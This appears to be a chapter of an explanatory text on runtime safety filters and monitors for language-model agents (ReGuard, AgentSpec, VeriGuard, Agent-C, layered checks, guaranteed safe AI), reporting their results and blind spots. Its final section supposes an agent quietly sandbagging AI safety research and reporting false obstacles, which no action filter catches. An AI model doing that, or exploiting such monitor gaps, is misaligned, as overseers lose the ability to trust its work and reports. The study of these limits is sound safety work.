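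Someone first has to define a failure margin, ℓ(s), which is positive while state s is safe and negative after a failure. For a shopping agent, it is the budget minus the total in the cart. ReGuard receives only text, so it works from an internal summary, z, of what it has read and done. The value of a situation is the smallest margin the system will ever have if the agent acts as safely as it can:

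$$V(z) = \max_{\pi}\ \min_{t\ge 0}\ \ell(s_t)$$

where π is a policy. This is the value that Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes, without the opposing disturbance. A grid over all possible texts is out of the question, so ReGuard learns an approximation by trial and error in a simulator. For each action a, it learns a score

$$Q(z,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(s') + \gamma\,\min\Big\{\ell(s'),\ \max_{a'}Q(z',a')\Big\}$$

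where s′ and z′ describe the situation after the action and γ is a discount factor, here 0.99. Suppose an action leaves a car 2 metres from an obstacle, but even the best steering from there will take it half a metre inside. The score is 0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (−0.5), or about −0.48. A filter that checked only the present distance would allow the action, while ReGuard rejects it and substitutes the action with the highest score.

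ReGuard uses a small language model with about a billion parameters. In the driving test, the model received a text description of the car's position, its heading and its distances to two round obstacles and the edges of the road. The car moved at constant speed and could only turn left, turn right or go straight. Pandya and colleagues modified the score for this test so that the backup would also learn to reach the far end of the road. They then let each backup steer for the whole run.

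| Backup | Reached the end safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Same training method, given the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Trained on a language model's ratings of single actions | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, no special training | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o, no special training | 31.7% | 68.2% |

Working from text raised ReGuard's failure rate by about eight percentage points compared with a backup that had the true state. Training on ratings of single actions raised it far more, because the model giving the ratings predicted poorly where each action would lead. The backup with the true state was also a learned approximation, so its 13.2% failure rate isn't necessarily the lowest possible.

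ReGuard's monitor wrongly rejected only about 1% of the actions from which the best backup could have stayed safe, so it rarely intervenes unnecessarily. But it flagged only 56% of the actions from which its own backup went on to fail. It overestimates its backup's ability to recover, which is the most serious kind of error for a safety filter.

Pandya and colleagues also used ReGuard as a filter around three language models of different sizes, overriding them only when its monitor predicted a failure. The same filter, without retraining, gave all three the highest success rate of any method tested. Pairing a more conventional monitor with a separately trained backup hardly helped, even though that backup had done almost as well as the best one when it acted alone. The conventional monitor had learned to recognize only actions that would cause a failure on the next step, so the backup took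 over too late. The difference between the constraint set and the envelope therefore matters for language models as it does for cars.

In the shopping test, the agent began with an overfull cart and had time to remove at most five items before checkout. ReGuard kept the total under $50 in seven of eight cases, and so did GPT-4o without special training. The small model that ReGuard started from succeeded in five cases. With only eight cases, the difference between five and seven could easily be chance. A short conventional program could also solve the problem by removing the five most expensive items. The test shows that a network can learn to protect a budget by reading a web page, but not that a spending limit needs a learned filter.

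In a third test, ReGuard could act only by giving written advice to a language model playing a human driver. Pandya and colleagues supplied the correct manoeuvre, so ReGuard only had to phrase it persuasively. The advice raised the success rate from 44.9% to 64.2% for an ordinary driver, and from 26.4% to 41.6% for a driver who listened only to urgent warnings. With the second driver, ReGuard learned to stress the danger and put its instructions in capitals. That driver still failed in 57.1% of runs, which suggests how much less effective a backup is when it has to act through someone else.

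ReGuard has no formal guarantee, and nobody has verified its envelope or its backup. It also needs a simulator that can detect failures. Such a simulator is feasible for a car or a cart, but nobody can reliably simulate how thousands of customers will understand an advertisement. Each filter enforces one fixed definition of failure, and the filter for the shopping site took 150 hours to train on one graphics processor.

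### Rules about tool calls

Other researchers write explicit rules and check each tool call against them. AgentSpec is a language for such rules, each of which has a triggering event, a condition and a response. For example, when a household robot is about to pour something, one rule stops it if the target isn't on a list of things that may get wet, such as houseplants. VeriGuard adds a proof about the program that applies the rules, and Agent-C adds one about the tool calls themselves. The table gives their published results, which aren't comparable between rows because they come from different tests.

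| System and agent | What the proof covers | Violations or successful attacks, before and after | Tasks completed, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec, household robot | No proof | Up to 78.6%, depending on the hazard; 0% | 58.6%; 54.3% |
| VeriGuard, Gemini 2.5 Flash | The rule-checking program | 51.9%; 0% | 42.1%; 63.3% |
| VeriGuard, Claude Sonnet 4 | The rule-checking program | 49.9%; 0% | 89.0%; 85.1% |
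| Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Each tool call | 22.6%; 0% | 71.8%; 75.2% |
| Agent-C, GPT-5 | Each tool call | 16.3%; 0% | 66.1%; 70.6% |

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) also tested its rules on an agent given 750 risky programming requests. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them. In another 58, the agent had not written the requested bug, so there was nothing to flag. Excluding those, the rules caught 91%. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged about one in six harmless, so those interventions were needless. Checking the rules took only a few milliseconds, compared with 10 to 25 seconds for an average run.

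Writing rules takes work, so Wang and colleagues asked OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, to do it. Its rules for the robot missed 29% of the dangerous situations. One did not cover the danger of putting a kettle full of wine on the stove. Another banned all pouring, so the robot could not have watered the houseplants. Newer models would presumably do better, but someone would still have to check that the rules express what the user meant.

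VeriGuard uses language models both to write its rules and to apply them. One model turns a plain-English request into a short program and a set of logical constraints. A conventional verifier then tries to prove that the program always satisfies the constraints, and the model revises the program until the proof succeeds. When the agent proposes an action, a language model reads the agent's text and fills in the program's inputs, such as the recipient of an email.

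The proof therefore covers only whether the program meets its constraints. If the constraints don't match the request, the verifier will prove that the program satisfies the wrong constraints. Even a correct program will approve the wrong email if the model extracts the wrong recipient from the text. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge the first problem and say that a user has to check the constraints by hand.

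VeriGuard's results also don't show that the proof made the agents safer. An unverified filter, which asked a language model whether each action broke the rules, also reduced successful attacks to 0%. When the team added VeriGuard's components one at a time, successful attacks fell to zero before they added the verifier. VeriGuard's clearest advantage was that its agents finished more tasks, 63.3% compared with 40.2% for the unverified filter on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The proof may still matter in cases the benchmark leaves out, where proofs are usually most useful.

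Agent-C's guarantee is the strongest of the three. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote rules about the order of tool calls. For example, an agent must identify a customer before opening an order, and the order must belong to that customer. Agent-C records every call. Before a new call runs, Agent-C translates the record, the new call and the rules into logical formulas, and a program called a solver checks whether they can all be true together. If they can't, Agent-C discards the call and the agent tries again. After too many failed attempts, Agent-C issues an error message, which changes nothing.

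Kamath and colleagues prove that if the record complied with the rules before a call, it still complies after any call that Agent-C allows. Like the Simplex proofs, this proof treats the controller, here a language model, as a black box. It assumes that no other program changes the shop's data during the check, so the guarantee could fail if an order's ownership changed in that time.

Agent-C treats a record as compliant if some continuation would satisfy the rules. Suppose one rule requires the agent to close every file it opens. Opening a file passes the check because the agent could still close it later. If the agent ends its session first, Agent-C marks the session as having ended in error, but nothing closes the file. In runtime assurance terms, Agent-C has checked that a safe way out exists but has no backup controller to take it. This gap doesn't affect rules that only forbid actions,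 such as opening a stranger's order.

The number of completed tasks rose because Kamath and colleagues count a task as completed only if the agent obeyed the rules throughout. A restriction can't make an agent more capable, but when it blocks an action that would have broken a rule, the agent still has a chance to finish the task within the rules.

All of these rules apply to actions. Agent-C can stop an agent from refunding money to the wrong account, but it doesn't check whether the agent's explanation to the customer is true.

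### Whether one checkpoint is enough

Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single layer of checks, however good, can make an agent safe. They divide safety into three questions answerable at different times. The first is whether a plan follows the user's wishes and the relevant policies, which can be settled before the agent observes anything. The second is whether conditions suit the plan, which depends on sensor readings just before the agent acts. The third is whether each movement is safe, which depends on what happens during the movement.

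Their example is a care robot that has to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18. The first layer rejects any plan that would disturb residents during rest hours. The second finds that Room 15 is closed for a clinical procedure and removes it from the plan. The third stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor. The separate layers are needed because nobody could have predicted the resident's movement when making the plan, and a collision filter would not normally check for rest hours.

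For each layer, an engineer estimates the probability that it does its job. If these are p₁, p₂ and p₃, then

$$P(\text{safe}) \ge p_1 + p_2 + p_3 - 2$$

whether or not the failures are independent. Three layers that each work 99% of the time guarantee only 97%. The two-channel argument of Littlewood and Rushby gave a much better figure because both channels had to fail before anything went wrong. Here each layer covers a different danger, so one failure is enough, and strengthening one layer can't make up for a weak one.

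The argument from timing is convincing, but it doesn't quite show that three separate layers are necessary. A filter that acts immediately before each tool call can have both the user's instructions and the latest data. Agent-C works this way when it looks up who owns an order. Bensalem and colleagues reply that such a filter would contain the three stages inside one component, so the dispute is partly about how to describe the same design. Their practical reason for separating the layers is that engineers can then estimate and audit each probability by itself. These estimates are hard to get for language models, since each step depends on everything before it, and developers would have to redo the estimates whenever they replaced the model.

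Suppose nobody asks the middle question before a security test. The testers tell an agent that it is in a simulation and ask it to break into a company's network, but a configuration error has connected its computer to the internet. The agent may then break into a real company's network. It might even notice signs that the company is real and carry on, because the testers told it that it was in a simulation.

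Rules about individual actions would probably not help, because the same actions are acceptable inside the simulation. The test's safety depends on a boundary that everyone assumes exists. When it is missing, the system starts outside its envelope, in the terms of the proofs. This case is more hopeful than the duty not to mislead, because the boundary is easy to measure. Before the agent starts, a simple program can test whether the computer can reach any address outside the simulation. A separate device can also block all traffic except to the test machines, whatever the agent has been told about where it is.

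### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this kind of assurance to much more capable AI, so that a system comes with a proof that it is safe. The approach has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a limit on the probability of harm rather than a promise that harm is impossible.

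These ingredients correspond closely to the model, constraint set and safety proof of a conventional filter. However, this approach is much more ambitious, because the world model would have to cover everything relevant that the AI might affect. A few equations are enough to model a braking car, but the model for an AI that designs medicines would have to include a good deal of human biology.

In 2024 the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme to develop the idea. ARIA planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would assess and limit the risks of other AI systems, and to try the approach in areas such as electricity grids and clinical trials. Electricity grids are a sensible place to start because engineers already have good models of them and can measure their limits.

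Andrew Dickson (2024) sets out the main objections in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. One is the familiar limit that a proof covers only a model. Another is that the harms people fear most, such as those involving biology, may be too complicated to model accurately enough for a proof to mean much.

The size of this problem depends on how likely the model is to be wrong in a way that matters. Suppose a verifier proves that the chance of harm is below one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model omits something important, in which case the proof no longer limits the chance of harm. The overall upper limit is then slightly above one in a hundred. Computers can now check extremely long proofs, and AI systems can write them, but neither ability does much to reduce the 1% chance that the model omits something important.

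Supporters can answer that a model doesn't need to be complete. An aircraft's filter uses a simplified model with a generous allowance for error, and a world model could do the same. This works when the size of the error is known, as it may be for a gust of wind or a worn brake. The argument is much less convincing when the model leaves out a whole mechanism, because there is then no basis for choosing the allowance.

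The specification may be the harder part, because people disagree about which sentences count as misleading, and even a perfect simulation of a customer's mind would not resolve that disagreement. Guaranteed safe AI therefore looks most promising for powerful systems with narrow jobs, where experts already agree on what must not happen. Sterling's system, a small example, uses proofs to enforce rules in healthcare billing, where regulations already set most of the limits.

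### Poor work inside every limit

An agent can also fail its user without doing anything forbidden. Suppose a model puts less effort into AI safety research than into other research and doesn't say so. On equally difficult programming tasks, it might complete 10% of the items when the instructions describe the work as safety research and 16% when they describe it as something else.

An agent could do poor research without taking any action that a filter would block. Abandoning a promising approach and reporting an obstacle are both normal parts of research. Each step would pass any reasonable rule, because the failure is in what the agent didn't do. Yu and colleagues saw a more innocent version of this when agents correctly calculated a company's average profit, then recalculated it until they ran out of turns. A filter can catch that by counting repeated calls, but poor research has no such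 simple sign.

The gap shows up only in comparisons over many tasks. If the tasks were independent, a tester would need to grade about 500 of each kind for a good chance of distinguishing a 10% success rate from a 16% one. The tester would also have to think of comparing those two kinds of task.

A rule that required good work would also need a backup controller that could take over and do the work well. The driving system with a mission had the same problem. For research, the backup would have to be able to do research itself, which would make it about as hard to verify as the program it replaced.
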